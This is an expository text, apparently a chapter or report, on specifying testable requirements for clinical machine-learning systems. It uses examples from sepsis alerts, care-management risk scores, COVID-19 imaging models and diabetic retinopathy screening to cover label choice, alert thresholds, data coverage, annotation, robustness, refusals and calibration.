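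Sometimes an organisation can pay for a better label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from targets that are unmeasured because of practical barriers, such as detailed health needs. A hospital could get better sepsis labels by having clinicians review a sample of charts.

If the proxy has to stay, adding inputs can make predictions of the true outcome worse. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, re-examined the care-management case using synthetic data released by the original researchers. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 inputs and the other on only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model found more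 of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it enrolled more Black patients. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects access to care, so it can push a prediction of need in the wrong direction. Their rule is to drop an input if, given the other inputs, it is correlated in opposite directions with the proxy and the true outcome. Applying the rule requires assumptions about the true outcome, which data scientists usually cannot observe.

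Several newer methods help to detect a bad proxy:

- Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, analyse when a second proxy can reveal unfairness that the first one hides. Suppose a blood test depends on a patient's group only through the patient's actual health. If groups with the same score differ on the blood test, they also differ in health. The absence of a difference shows less, because a noisy test can mask one.
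- *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compares candidate labels before full development. On the care-management data, its developers needed only 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the total, to identify the label with the least bias.
- Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, tests whether a model predicts an acceptable outcome better than a forbidden one. In her university admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. A failure to pass is inconclusive. A hospital could use the test to check that its alert predicts sepsis better than it predicts whether a doctor already suspects sepsis.

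*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a prediction target, and that the real objection to it is ethical. The first claim seems too strong. Comparing cost with a second measure of health, separately for each group, is a fairly ordinary check, and it revealed the problem. But statistics can't establish that health is the right comparison, so someone has to make that decision.

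A useful target requirement therefore specifies the ideal target, the label used in its place, the reasons the two might diverge, and a second measure for checking the label. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes the question of whether the target is "an appropriate proxy for patient health care outcomes or needs". A supplier can answer yes without doing any work. It is harder to satisfy a requirement that patients with equal scores turn out to be equally ill when clinicians review their charts.

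### From a threshold to a workload

The alert threshold also determines how much work the nurses have. Suppose a nurse spends 15 minutes on each page from the earlier sepsis alert, which has 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity.

| Per 1,000 patients | 5% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Cases caught | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| False alarms | 95 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 30% | 14% |
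| Nursing time on all alerts | 34 hours | 28.5 hours |
| Nursing time per case caught | 51 minutes | 107 minutes |

The nurses on the second ward do slightly less work in total, but they spend twice as long for each case they catch. The alert would meet a limit of 140 alerts per 1,000 patients on both wards, but it would meet a requirement that 25 percent of alerts be correct only on the first. To reach 25 percent on the second ward with the same sensitivity, the model would need a specificity of about 95 percent. The hospital could reach 25 percent by raising the alert threshold, but it would then miss more cases. A workload requirement should therefore set both a maximum number of alerts and a minimum share of correct ones, and specify the prevalence at which they apply.

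The specification also has to define what counts as one alert. The table counts one decision per patient, but software that computes a score every fifteen minutes makes 96 decisions per patient per day. If one in ten of those scores wrongly triggered a page, 950 patients without sepsis would generate 9,120 false pages a day. A requirement of 90 percent specificity is therefore ambiguous unless the specification defines whether it applies to each score, day or hospital stay.

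*Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) lists control of false positives among the practical requirements on clinical models, because too many false positives cause alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alarms. A later section covers how sepsis alerts have performed in hospitals.

### Net benefit

A limit on workload does not settle how many false alarms a caught case is worth. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, makes that explicit. It starts from the threshold probability, *p*ₜ, the lowest risk at which a decision-maker would intervene. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of prostate biopsy. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has a threshold probability of 10 percent. The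 odds are 1 to 9, so this doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The formula is

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*, where *w* = *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ)

The first term is the share of patients whom the alert correctly flags. The second is the share it wrongly flags, multiplied by the weight *w* to put both terms in the same unit. On the first ward, with a threshold probability of 10 percent, the result is 0.040 − 0.095 × 1/9, or about 0.029. The alert is worth as much as one that finds 29 cases per 1,000 patients and never gives a false alarm.

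| Threshold probability | False alarms that equal one missed case | Net benefit per 1,000, 5% prevalence | Net benefit per 1,000, 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 35 | 11 |
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 5 |
| 20% | 4 | 16 | −8.5 |

Never paging has a net benefit of zero, so on the second ward a hospital that equates one missed case with four false alarms is better off without this alert. In general, an alert is better than none only if the threshold probability is below the share of alerts that are correct. The other baseline is paging for every patient, which can be the best policy when a missed case is very harmful. A hospital could write this requirement: "For threshold probabilities from 5 to 20 percent, the alert has a higher net benefit on our patients than paging for everyone or for no one."

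The table keeps the alert threshold fixed to show the effect of the ratio. With a well-calibrated model, a hospital that would act at a 10 percent risk should set its alert at 10 percent, which would change the sensitivity and specificity. Calibration is therefore a separate requirement. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a model reports a tenth of every true risk, so a patient with a 40 percent risk is told it is 4 percent and might decline a biopsy.

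The right ratio depends on what happens after the alert. In emergency triage, the *Playbook* gives more weight to missed cases, because an assessment is quick and the team can then move on to another patient. In care management, an unnecessary enrolment takes a place from someone who needs it. A sepsis alert that prompts a nurse to look at the patient therefore justifies a lower threshold than one that starts antibiotics automatically.

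Net benefit gives the hundredth false alarm the same weight as the first, although a nurse who has answered dozens of false pages may ignore the next one. The specification therefore has to keep the limit on workload alongside net benefit.

### Who should set the ratio?

Any alert threshold implies a ratio between the gain from a correct decision and the loss from a false alarm. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast irradiation, states that both are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. That is a good reason to distrust a single precise figure, but if the hospital leaves the ratio out of the document, it probably inherits the supplier's.

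People also have good reasons to disagree about the threshold. In the biopsy example, a patient with young children may want a biopsy at a low risk, while an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures may want one only at a higher risk. A doctor can apply a different threshold to each, but a ward alert usually has one threshold for everybody, including patients who never learn that it exists.

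Suppose that a hospital's purchasers, who pay for nursing time, consider one missed case as bad as four false alarms, while its clinicians put the number at nine and its patients at nineteen. On the first ward, all three groups would want the alert, so they need not agree on a ratio before buying it. On this basis, Vickers and colleagues recommend a model when it has the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable preferences. On the second ward, the purchasers would reject the alert, but the clinicians and patients would want it.

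Averaging over thresholds does not resolve this. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026), a study of screening for opioid misuse, adds up net benefit over a range of thresholds to get a single figure. On the second ward, the average between 5 and 20 percent is slightly positive, at about 1.7 per 1,000, which hides the purchasers' objection. Averaging also gives every threshold in the range equal weight, which is itself a decision about whose view counts.

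The supplier has the weakest claim to set the ratio, since it suffers neither the missed cases nor the false alarms. Patients have a strong claim because they bear most of the harm, and clinicians know what a page leads to. There are some precedents for involving them. The *Playbook* describes a health plan whose ethics programme brought together providers, employers, policy makers and patients to write a framework for using and buying algorithms. At a medical centre, emergency physicians and nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss. Neither effort is reported to have produced a numerical ratio. A committee may find counts easier to discuss than a ratio, since they require no statistical training. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (2026) reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at several thresholds.

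Purchasers have a legitimate say in how many nurses the hospital can afford, but they should state this as a separate workload limit instead of building it into the ratio. Clinicians and patients can then set the range of acceptable ratios based on harm. If the workload limit forces the alert threshold above what that range allows, the specification will show that the hospital is missing the additional cases because it has too few nurses, not because anyone judged them unimportant.

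## What must be required of the data?

After a hospital has chosen a target and a threshold, the developer must assemble the examples the model learns from. In conventional software, a design document breaks the requirement down until a programmer knows what code to write, and a reviewer can check it for missing cases. For supervised learning, Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, suggest treating the data as the detailed requirements for the component's behaviour. On this view, if no training photograph shows an eye with a cataract, the requirements don't specify what the component should do for eyes with cataracts.

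Mattioli and colleagues therefore want every requirement that the system places on the component to lead to a requirement on the model, the data or both. GR4ML's data preparation view shows how tables reach the algorithm, while data requirements specify what the tables must contain. The comparison with a design document is imperfect, because a design document contains roughly what its writers put into it, whereas a dataset also contains unintended regularities that a model can learn.

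### From operating conditions to coverage targets

Diabetic retinopathy screening is a good example because several countries have tried models for it. The disease damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye and can cause blindness. A nurse photographs each eye, and a specialist or a model decides whether any damage is "referable", meaning serious enough to send the patient to an eye doctor.

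Data are relevant if they come from the component's operating conditions, which are the patients, equipment, places and circumstances for which it is specified. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* concerns a model that its developers built on photographs of dilated pupils and then applied to community screening, where pupils are not dilated. A relevance requirement for such a programme could read: "All test photographs, and at least half of the training photographs, come from routine screening of undilated eyes with the camera models that the clinics use."

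Data are complete if they cover the patient groups and equipment within the operating conditions. Mattioli and colleagues propose listing the attributes that describe each example and stating how much variety the dataset needs in each, including rare cases. For retinopathy, the attributes might be the camera model, the pupil, the room lighting, the patient's age and disease severity. A testable requirement would be: "The test set contains at least 100 eyes with referable disease for every camera model and every age band."

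Three cameras, two pupil states, two lighting levels, four age bands and five severity grades already give 240 combinations. A team could test equal numbers from each, as engineers often do with ordinary software. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that the customer could not tell from the resulting accuracy figure how the system performs in use. In his example, a classifier recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. If the requirement does not specify the mix of animals, one tester could correctly report an accuracy of 94 percent using 900 cats and 100 dogs, and another 86 percent using 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7 percent.

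Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the description of the operating conditions. Engineers first write an ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur and their attributes, which divides all situations into classes. They then specify how common each attribute is and how attributes depend on one another, for instance that older patients more often have cataracts. Algorithms combine these statements into a probability for every class, and testers draw their cases according to these probabilities. Engineers should keep dividing classes until the component's failure rate is likely to be uniform within each class, though he admits that they can hardly do this systematically.

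A distribution also makes it possible to say when testing can stop. To measure a failure rate near *p* to within a margin *d*, testers need about

*n* = (*z* / *d*)² × *p*

cases, where *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Suppose a screening programme expects the model to miss 5 percent of eyes with referable disease and wants to know that rate to within 2 percentage points. It needs about 480 such eyes. If one eye in ten has referable disease, nurses have to photograph about 4,800.

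A model can meet an overall rate and still perform badly for one group, like the wheelchair users in Kästner's train example. Wiesbrock would therefore require the rate to hold for each group, and would test this by fixing the group and drawing all other attributes from their distribution within it. The screening programme would then need 480 diseased eyes in every group that is to have a separate figure.

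The probabilities are domain assumptions, and writing them down lets a hospital compare them with its own records. But someone has to find the numbers, and Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains, not on patients. A screening programme can often avoid this modelling by testing on consecutive patients, because such a sample already has the right mix of characteristics, including dependencies between them that no engineer thought of. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes an independent evaluation in the English programme that used 20,258 consecutive screening episodes.

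Consecutive patients represent only the clinics they attend, however, so an explicit distribution is more useful to a hospital that buys a model tested elsewhere. The hospital can sort the old test cases into classes and re-weight the results to match its own patients. This works only if the old tests include every class the hospital will encounter, such as images from each type of camera it uses.

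### Balance and size

Balance concerns how many examples the data contain for each possible answer. Most people who attend screening have healthy eyes, so their photographs include few examples of severe disease. Developers can correct this by collecting more photographs of diseased eyes or discarding some of healthy ones, but the data then no longer resemble the screening population. A model trained on such data may overestimate the risk for ordinary patients, so its developers need to check the calibration afterwards. The requirement should therefore set different proportions for the training and test data: "Each grade of severity makes up at least 10 percent of the training photographs, and the test set keeps the proportions found in screening."

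In *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems*, Yamani, AlAmoudi and colleagues (2025) tried to turn such considerations into a procedure for people without machine-learning expertise. They collected 14 concerns from the literature in four categories: quantity, quality, management and ethics. They arranged these in a goal diagram and added two flowcharts for adapting it. The first sets targets for size and balance based on the type of prediction. The second adjusts the diagram to the context; health records, for example, make privacy and security more important. The user then scores a candidate dataset from 0 to 100, and the suggested rule is to reject anything below 70.

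The size targets are the weakest part. For classification from tables, the acceptable minimum is ten records per class or ten per input variable, whichever is greater. For images, it is 100 per class if the developers start from a pre-trained model and 1,000 if they start from scratch. Yamani and colleagues acknowledge that the "rule of 10" comes from practitioners' experience and has no firm theoretical basis. By this rule, a sepsis model with 30 inputs would need data from 300 patients. On a ward where 5 percent of patients have sepsis, only about 15 of those 300 would have it.

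They applied the procedure to a real project that tried to diagnose anaemia from videos of fingertips. The project's researchers had planned to recruit 100 people, and the planned dataset had a promising score. They recruited 80, which was still twice the minimum of 40 for four classes, but too few were men, had fair skin, or had moderate or severe anaemia. Even after the researchers discarded some healthy participants, the four classes were in the ratio 3:5:12:40. The lights on the recording device also faded towards the end. The project stopped after the model missed many cases and performed poorly on fair skin.

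The procedure rated the collected dataset poorly, but Yamani and colleagues already knew how the project had ended. A second example, on forecasting sunlight for solar panels, shows that a figure for how much data is needed can mislead even when it is based on an experiment. Two years of data were enough for one Saudi city but not for Najran, where months of readings were missing and the two years had unusual rainfall. A hospital that trains a model on data from two winters could have the same problem if one of them had an unusual flu season.

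### Annotation needs its own specification

Even when the target is right, labellers have to interpret it. A requirement on labels must therefore specify who labels the data, which rule they follow and what happens when they disagree.

Retinopathy has an established grading scale, the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale, but *Variability in grading diabetic retinopathy using retinal photography* (Xiao, Wong and colleagues, 2023) points out that people with very different levels of expertise often apply it. Specialists also miss cases. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), which reports a trial of Google's screening system in Thailand, compared regional retina specialists with a reference standard set by other retina specialists through adjudication. The regional specialists found 84.8 percent of the sight-threatening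 cases. If a developer had used their grades as labels, about one in seven of these cases would have been mislabeled.

The scale also doesn't determine how to combine several photographs of one eye. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, one referable photograph makes the eye referable, and two or more ungradable ones make it ungradable. If a single ungradable photograph made an eye ungradable, the same photographs would give different labels and a different measured performance.

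Labels should also rest on evidence that the model does not see. In studies of COVID-19, doctors often diagnosed other kinds of pneumonia from the scan alone, and the model then had to predict that diagnosis from the same scan. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) warn in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* that this makes performance look better than it is. Experts have to judge retinopathy from the photograph itself, so the usual remedy is a panel. In *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, three retina specialists settled the reference grades. A requirement could read: "Three retina specialists grade every test photograph independently and discuss any disagreement. When a second panel re-grades 300 of the photographs, the two panels agree on referral for at least 95 percent." The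 developer should keep the individual grades, because the photographs on which specialists disagreed show where the rule is unclear.

The most detailed method for writing such rules comes from the car industry. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda et al., 2025) presents two documents. The first is a negotiation card, adapted from the one in MLTE, the testing process described earlier. Before labelling starts, the car maker, its supplier and the annotation firm use the card to agree on the system's objectives, its operating conditions and sampling plan, legal and ethical limits, the tools and list of classes, quality checks, and who may change the guidelines. The second is a template for individual rules. Each rule states when and in what setting it applies, what the annotator shall do and within what limits, and includes a reason, a test and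 a link back to the card.

The example is automatic emergency braking. The car maker wants no missed road users, the supplier needs to tell pedestrians from faster riders, and the annotation firm struggles with reflections and half-hidden people. If a parked car hides someone's legs, one annotator might draw a box around the visible torso and another around the whole body. The rule requires a box around the whole body, with the hidden part estimated, because the software that predicts the person's path needs the position of the feet. The template has three types of rule, and the last column of the table adds invented counterparts for retinal photographs.

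| Type of rule | Emergency braking | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Label a person pushing a scooter as a pedestrian | Give the eye the grade of its worst photograph |
| Edge case | Ignore a reflection with no physical object behind it | If a dark spot appears in the same place in photographs of both eyes, treat it as dust on the lens |
| Exception | Flag a frame too blurred to show what kind of road user it contains | Mark the photograph ungradable if blur hides the centre of the retina |

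The card in this example also sets quotas, such as at least 10 percent wheelchair users, a far higher share than on most streets. This higher share helps the model learn, but a test set with the same quota would need re-weighting before anyone reported an overall accuracy.

Peng and colleagues evaluated DARS against a published list of 18 kinds of annotation error and their 44 root causes. DARS addresses at least one cause of each kind of error. The card addresses 29 causes and the template 18, which suggests that many labelling errors arise because people never agreed on the task. But its developers did this matching themselves, on paper, and nobody has yet shown that annotators who use DARS make fewer mistakes. A template also cannot prevent fatigue, and the errors and the example both come from the car industry.

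### Provenance: the COVID-19 control group

Provenance is the record of where each example came from. In 2020, researchers hurried to build models that would detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts and colleagues screened 2,212 studies that appeared between January and early October, examined the 61 that were documented well enough to assess, and found none of them fit for clinical use.

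In 16 of the 61 papers, the control group came from a public collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five, while the patients with COVID-19 were adults. A model could therefore score well by telling adults from children, even on a held-out test set drawn from the same sources. Roberts and colleagues inferred this from the make-up of the data without examining each model, but they cite an experiment that makes it plausible. In that experiment, other researchers removed the lungs from the images, and a model could still identify which collection an image came from, with an area under the curve between 0.92 and nearly 1.

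This requirement would have caught the fault: "In the training and test sets, patients with and without COVID-19 come from the same hospitals, and their median ages differ by no more than five years."

Developers could have known to write this requirement, because comparing patients with controls of a similar age is ordinary practice in medical research. Giunchiglia and colleagues cite the episode to argue that developers can state some requirements before they collect any data. But many developers probably didn't know whose images they had. The papers commonly failed to mention the children's ages, and 26 of the 37 deep-learning papers did not report the demographics of their datasets. People had also merged public collections and released them under new names, creating what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein" datasets. One team tested its model on a supposedly external dataset that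 contained both of the datasets used to train it.

A provenance requirement would have exposed both problems without anyone having to suspect children in particular: "The developer traces every image to the hospital that took it, reports the age and sex of the patients for each diagnosis, and shows that no patient appears in both the training and the test set." General requirements like this are valuable because people cannot list every shortcut in advance. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) notes that developers usually detect shortcuts in medical images only once the model starts to misclassify. Some shortcuts, though, are obvious to people who know how the images are taken. Radiographers often take X-rays from the front for very sick patients who cannot stand, so a model may associate the angle of the picture with severe disease. A radiographer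 could have pointed this out to a data scientist with no clinical experience.

### Input quality: retinopathy screening in Thailand

The sixth kind of requirement concerns the inputs the component receives in use. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and a result could take ten weeks. Google's model could return a result in under ten minutes, with an accuracy above 90 percent in the laboratory. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how Google's researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months.

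The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain quality. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, describe a tension between the model's thresholds for data quality and the data that clinics with few resources could supply.

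The model graded accurately. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues tested it at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020 and measured a sensitivity of 91.4 percent and a specificity of 95.4 percent for sight-threatening disease. Rejecting a blurred photograph is also safer than guessing. But sensitivity and specificity do not measure how many patients leave without a grade. If the model rejected one photograph in five, and each patient had one photograph per eye, up to 40 percent of patients could have had at least one eye without a grade.

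A requirement that would have caught this is: "Among 300 consecutive patients at each clinic, photographed by its own nurses with its own camera and lighting, the system grades both eyes of at least 95 percent. Across all clinics, its sensitivity for referable disease is at least 90 percent." Without the second sentence, a developer could meet the requirement by accepting worse pictures. The wider system also needs a requirement for handling ungradable pictures. Google's researchers changed their protocol so that eye specialists reviewed these pictures alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral.

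The developers could have known to write the requirement, but not from the data they had. They knew that the model would reject some pictures, since they had set the standard themselves, and the nurses knew what the rooms were like. A few days of ordinary photographs from each clinic would probably have shown what share the model would reject, which turned out to be a fifth. The approval rules focused on accuracy, so they gave the developers little reason to check. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* later advised that training data should reflect the quality of data in real conditions. It would have been harder to foresee how people would respond to a rejection. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing pictures while patients who had arrived at six in the morning waited.

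## What must be required of the model's behaviour?

Good data make a good model more likely, but a hospital deciding whether to accept the finished model also needs requirements on its outputs. These often begin as a sentence like "the model shall be accurate". A tester couldn't show that a model fails this requirement, because it doesn't define accuracy or set a minimum.

### From a vague sentence to a testable one

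IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a patient has more than mild diabetic retinopathy, without a doctor checking the result. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports its results for 819 patients.

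The requirement first needs a metric, here sensitivity and specificity for more than mild retinopathy. The metric includes the reference standard, because a different grader would count different answers as errors. In the trial, an independent reading centre graded the disease. The requirement then needs a threshold for each measure. The trial's goals, discussed beforehand with the FDA, were a sensitivity above 85 percent and a specificity above 82.5 percent.

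These thresholds apply only to a particular population and particular conditions. The trial enrolled adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites, where ordinary staff took the photographs after four hours of training. An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory dataset, so a supplier free to choose the conditions could truthfully have reported that figure instead of the trial's 87.2 percent. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the staff's poorer photographs and partly to the reading centre's use of wider, stereoscopic photographs that the system did not receive.

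Finally, the requirement needs a confidence level, because a trial examines only a sample. For IDx-DR's sensitivity, the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent. The estimate exceeded the 85 percent goal, but the lower limit did not. Under a stricter rule requiring the lower limit to reach the threshold, IDx-DR would have failed on sensitivity and passed on specificity, where the interval ran from 88.3 to 92.7 percent. Either rule is defensible if the parties agree on it before the trial.

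AEYE-DS, a newer system than IDx-DR, had a lower sensitivity goal of 82 percent. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the manufacturer's staff, reports a sensitivity of 93 percent in the first of three studies, with a lower limit of 83.3 percent. This study supports a slightly higher minimum for AEYE-DS than for IDx-DR despite the lower goal, so comparing only the goals would mislead a buyer. In the two studies that used a handheld camera, the lower limits were 79 and 80 percent, so the conditions should also specify the camera.

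With all five parts and the stricter rule, "the model shall be accurate" becomes:

> The model detects more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, with a sensitivity of at least 85 percent and a specificity of at least 82.5 percent. The lower limit of each 95 percent confidence interval is at or above the corresponding threshold. Staff with four hours of training take the photographs in primary care offices, and an independent reading centre's grades are the reference standard.

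### Performance by patient group

The requirement above sets overall rates but none for individual patient groups. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of age, sex, race, ethnicity, blood-sugar control, lens condition or site on sensitivity, but this is weak evidence about the smallest groups. Only 12 of the 819 patients were Asian, and if they had the disease as often as the others, sensitivity among them was measured on about three cases.

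A supplier could pass a requirement of "no significant difference between groups" by testing fewer people, because small trials detect fewer differences. A limit on the gap between groups is not enough either, because a developer can meet it by making the model worse for the group it serves best. A minimum for each group avoids both problems: "The lower limit for sensitivity is at least 75 percent in each of the listed groups." Checking this takes only simple arithmetic but is expensive, because each group needs its own sample.

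### Calibration

IDx-DR gives a yes or a no, but the sepsis alert gives a risk, so it also needs a calibration requirement. Nobody can observe whether one patient's risk was 15 percent, since the patient either develops sepsis or does not. Testers have to pool patients with similar predictions, so the requirement applies to a group: "Among patients with a predicted risk between 10 and 20 percent, the share who develop sepsis is within three percentage points of the average prediction."

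If 500 patients fall into this band and each has a true risk of 15 percent, a perfectly calibrated model would still fail about 6 percent of the time by chance. A wider band would contain more patients, but errors in opposite directions could cancel out within it. The hospital should therefore concentrate its testing on risks around the alert threshold, where a wrong figure changes what the nurse does. Calibration is also not enough on its own. On a ward where 5 percent of patients develop sepsis, a model that gives everyone a risk of 5 percent is well calibrated but useless, because it does not distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

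### Robustness to stated changes

Lewis and colleagues define robustness as a component's ability to remain correct "under specified fault modes or conditions". Most of the effort goes into specifying those fault modes and conditions. A requirement such as "robust to poor images" doesn't specify which faults count, how severe they may be, or how much performance the model may lose.

In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a scale for the severity of changes to medical images. Of the 40 kinds of change they use, 12 are general, such as blur and noise, and 28 imitate faults of particular equipment, such as the streaks that metal causes in CT scans. They adjust each change until the altered image has a chosen structural similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. The mildest of their five levels runs from 0.90 to 0.98 and the most severe from 0.50 to 0.59. A hospital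 could then write: "When blur lowers structural similarity to between 0.80 and 0.89, sensitivity falls by no more than three percentage points."

Their results show why the requirement has to specify the faults. For models that outline organs or tumours, nine of the 15 most damaging changes were specific to medical imaging, so a general list would have missed them. In a test with questions about images, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that Google has since superseded, had the highest accuracy on clean images, at 67 percent. Its accuracy fell by 36 percentage points on altered images, compared with three points for MedGemma, a medical model.

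However, structural similarity measures how much the picture has changed, not whether the diagnosis is still visible. A slight blur might erase the tiny bleeds that indicate early retinopathy, while a large change in brightness might hide nothing important. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay et al., 2022) bases the limit on human vision instead. About 2,000 people looked at images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they contained a car. Some images were originals, and others had one of eight artificial changes, such as frost, blur or noise. The researchers scored the visible change from 0 to 1 and looked for where people's performance dropped significantly.

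For frost, people's accuracy held up to a score of 0.84, so a model's accuracy on images with frost up to this level must be at least as high as on the originals. The model must also be consistent. Up to a score of 0.91, it must keep its original answer as often as it does when the change is barely visible. Testers can check consistency without labels. Some models with high accuracy on altered images still changed their answers too often to meet this second requirement.

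None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence. The failure was often small. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was right on 99.6 percent of the originals and 99.1 percent of the frosted images. The requirement allows no loss, so even a model that performed equally well on both sets would usually fail to meet it with that confidence. A practical version would allow a margin, perhaps half a percentage point. Some failures were more serious. On small, low-resolution images, frost lowered other models' accuracy by two to five percentage points, although the human limit for those images was only 0.61. That lower limit shows that engineers cannot transfer a threshold from one kind of image to another.

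For retinal photographs, the viewers would have to be eye specialists, who are expensive and disagree with one another. But the experiment would also help determine when the model should decline to grade a photograph, because a sensible threshold is the point at which specialists can no longer grade it.

### Explainability

Habibullah (2025), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems*, reports that practitioners find explainability, fairness and robustness hard to measure because they are not quantifiable. (Non-functional requirements concern how well a system does something.) This seems too pessimistic for fairness and robustness, since testers can count errors once the parties have agreed which groups to compare and which input changes the model should handle. Explainability is harder to measure because an explanation's success depends on who reads it. The practitioners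 surveyed by Lewis and colleagues placed it among both the five attributes hardest to test and the five least important.

An explanation has to be faithful to the model and useful to its reader. Suppose the sepsis alert displays "high heart rate", which a nurse finds plausible, when the score rose because a doctor had ordered a blood test. A faithfulness requirement could be "In at least 190 of 200 alerts, replacing the measurement named as most important with a normal value lowers the score more than replacing any other measurement does." This test is approximate because the replacements can create combinations of values that no real patient has.

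A requirement for usefulness has to be tested with people. For example, it could read, "Twenty nurses each review ten alerts, five of which result from a faulty reading. At least 18 of the nurses identify four or more of those five." The result depends on the nurses' training and the screen as well as the model, so a supplier cannot guarantee it for the component alone.

### When the model must decline to answer

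Both retinopathy systems check image quality before they give a diagnosis. With AEYE-DS, if three attempts fail, the operator dilates the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times. If the sixth attempt fails, the system gives no result. The experience of the Thai clinics suggests that a requirement for withholding a result needs to specify when the system does so, a limit on how often, and a next step for the patient.

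The requirement must also state how the test counts refusals. IDx-DR declined to grade 33 of the 852 patients for whom the reading centre had a result, and ten of those 33 had the disease. The reported sensitivity excludes those ten. If they count as missed cases, the system found 173 of 208 cases, or 83 percent. If every clinic refers the patients the system declines to grade to an eye doctor, 183 of the 208 reach one, or 88 percent. Without a rule, a developer can improve the reported accuracy by letting the model decline difficult cases.

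Refusals can also fall mainly on one group. In the IDx-DR trial, 73 patients had no complete analysis, either because the system declined or because the reading centre's grading was missing. Nearly half of them had clouded or ungradable lenses, compared with a tenth of the other patients. Black patients made up 47 percent of the 73 and 28 percent of the others, though Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race. The limit on refusals should therefore apply to each group as well as overall.

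A model may also need to decline a question that is outside its task. IDx-DR reported "not detected" for six of 11 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The system looks only for diabetic eye disease, so this was not an error. But a patient could easily take the result to mean that their eyes are healthy, so the specification should also cover the wording of a negative result.

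### Logical requirements

Some requirements follow from the meaning of an output alone. A patient's risk of developing diabetes within six years cannot be lower than the risk within five, because the six years include the five. Predicted risk must therefore never fall as the time horizon lengthens.

Giunchiglia and colleagues tested whether ordinary models obey this rule. They selected UK Biobank participants aged 40 or older with no history of diabetes. UK Biobank is a study of about 500,000 people who enrolled in England, Wales and Scotland between 2006 and 2010. The inputs were the 18 variables of QDiabetes, an existing risk score. After filling in missing values, the researchers trained a separate model for each horizon from one to ten years, using logistic regression, random forests (which combine many decision trees), XGBoost (which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors)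 and neural networks. They averaged the results over five random starting points.

About 20 percent of patients had predictions that broke the rule at least once with logistic regression and random forests, compared with over 99 percent with XGBoost and neural networks. Each horizon had its own separately trained model, so nothing in training tied the six-year prediction to the five-year one. Even the better methods were unreliable for individuals. Only logistic regression satisfied the rule for one of the two example patients, and only the random forest did for the other.

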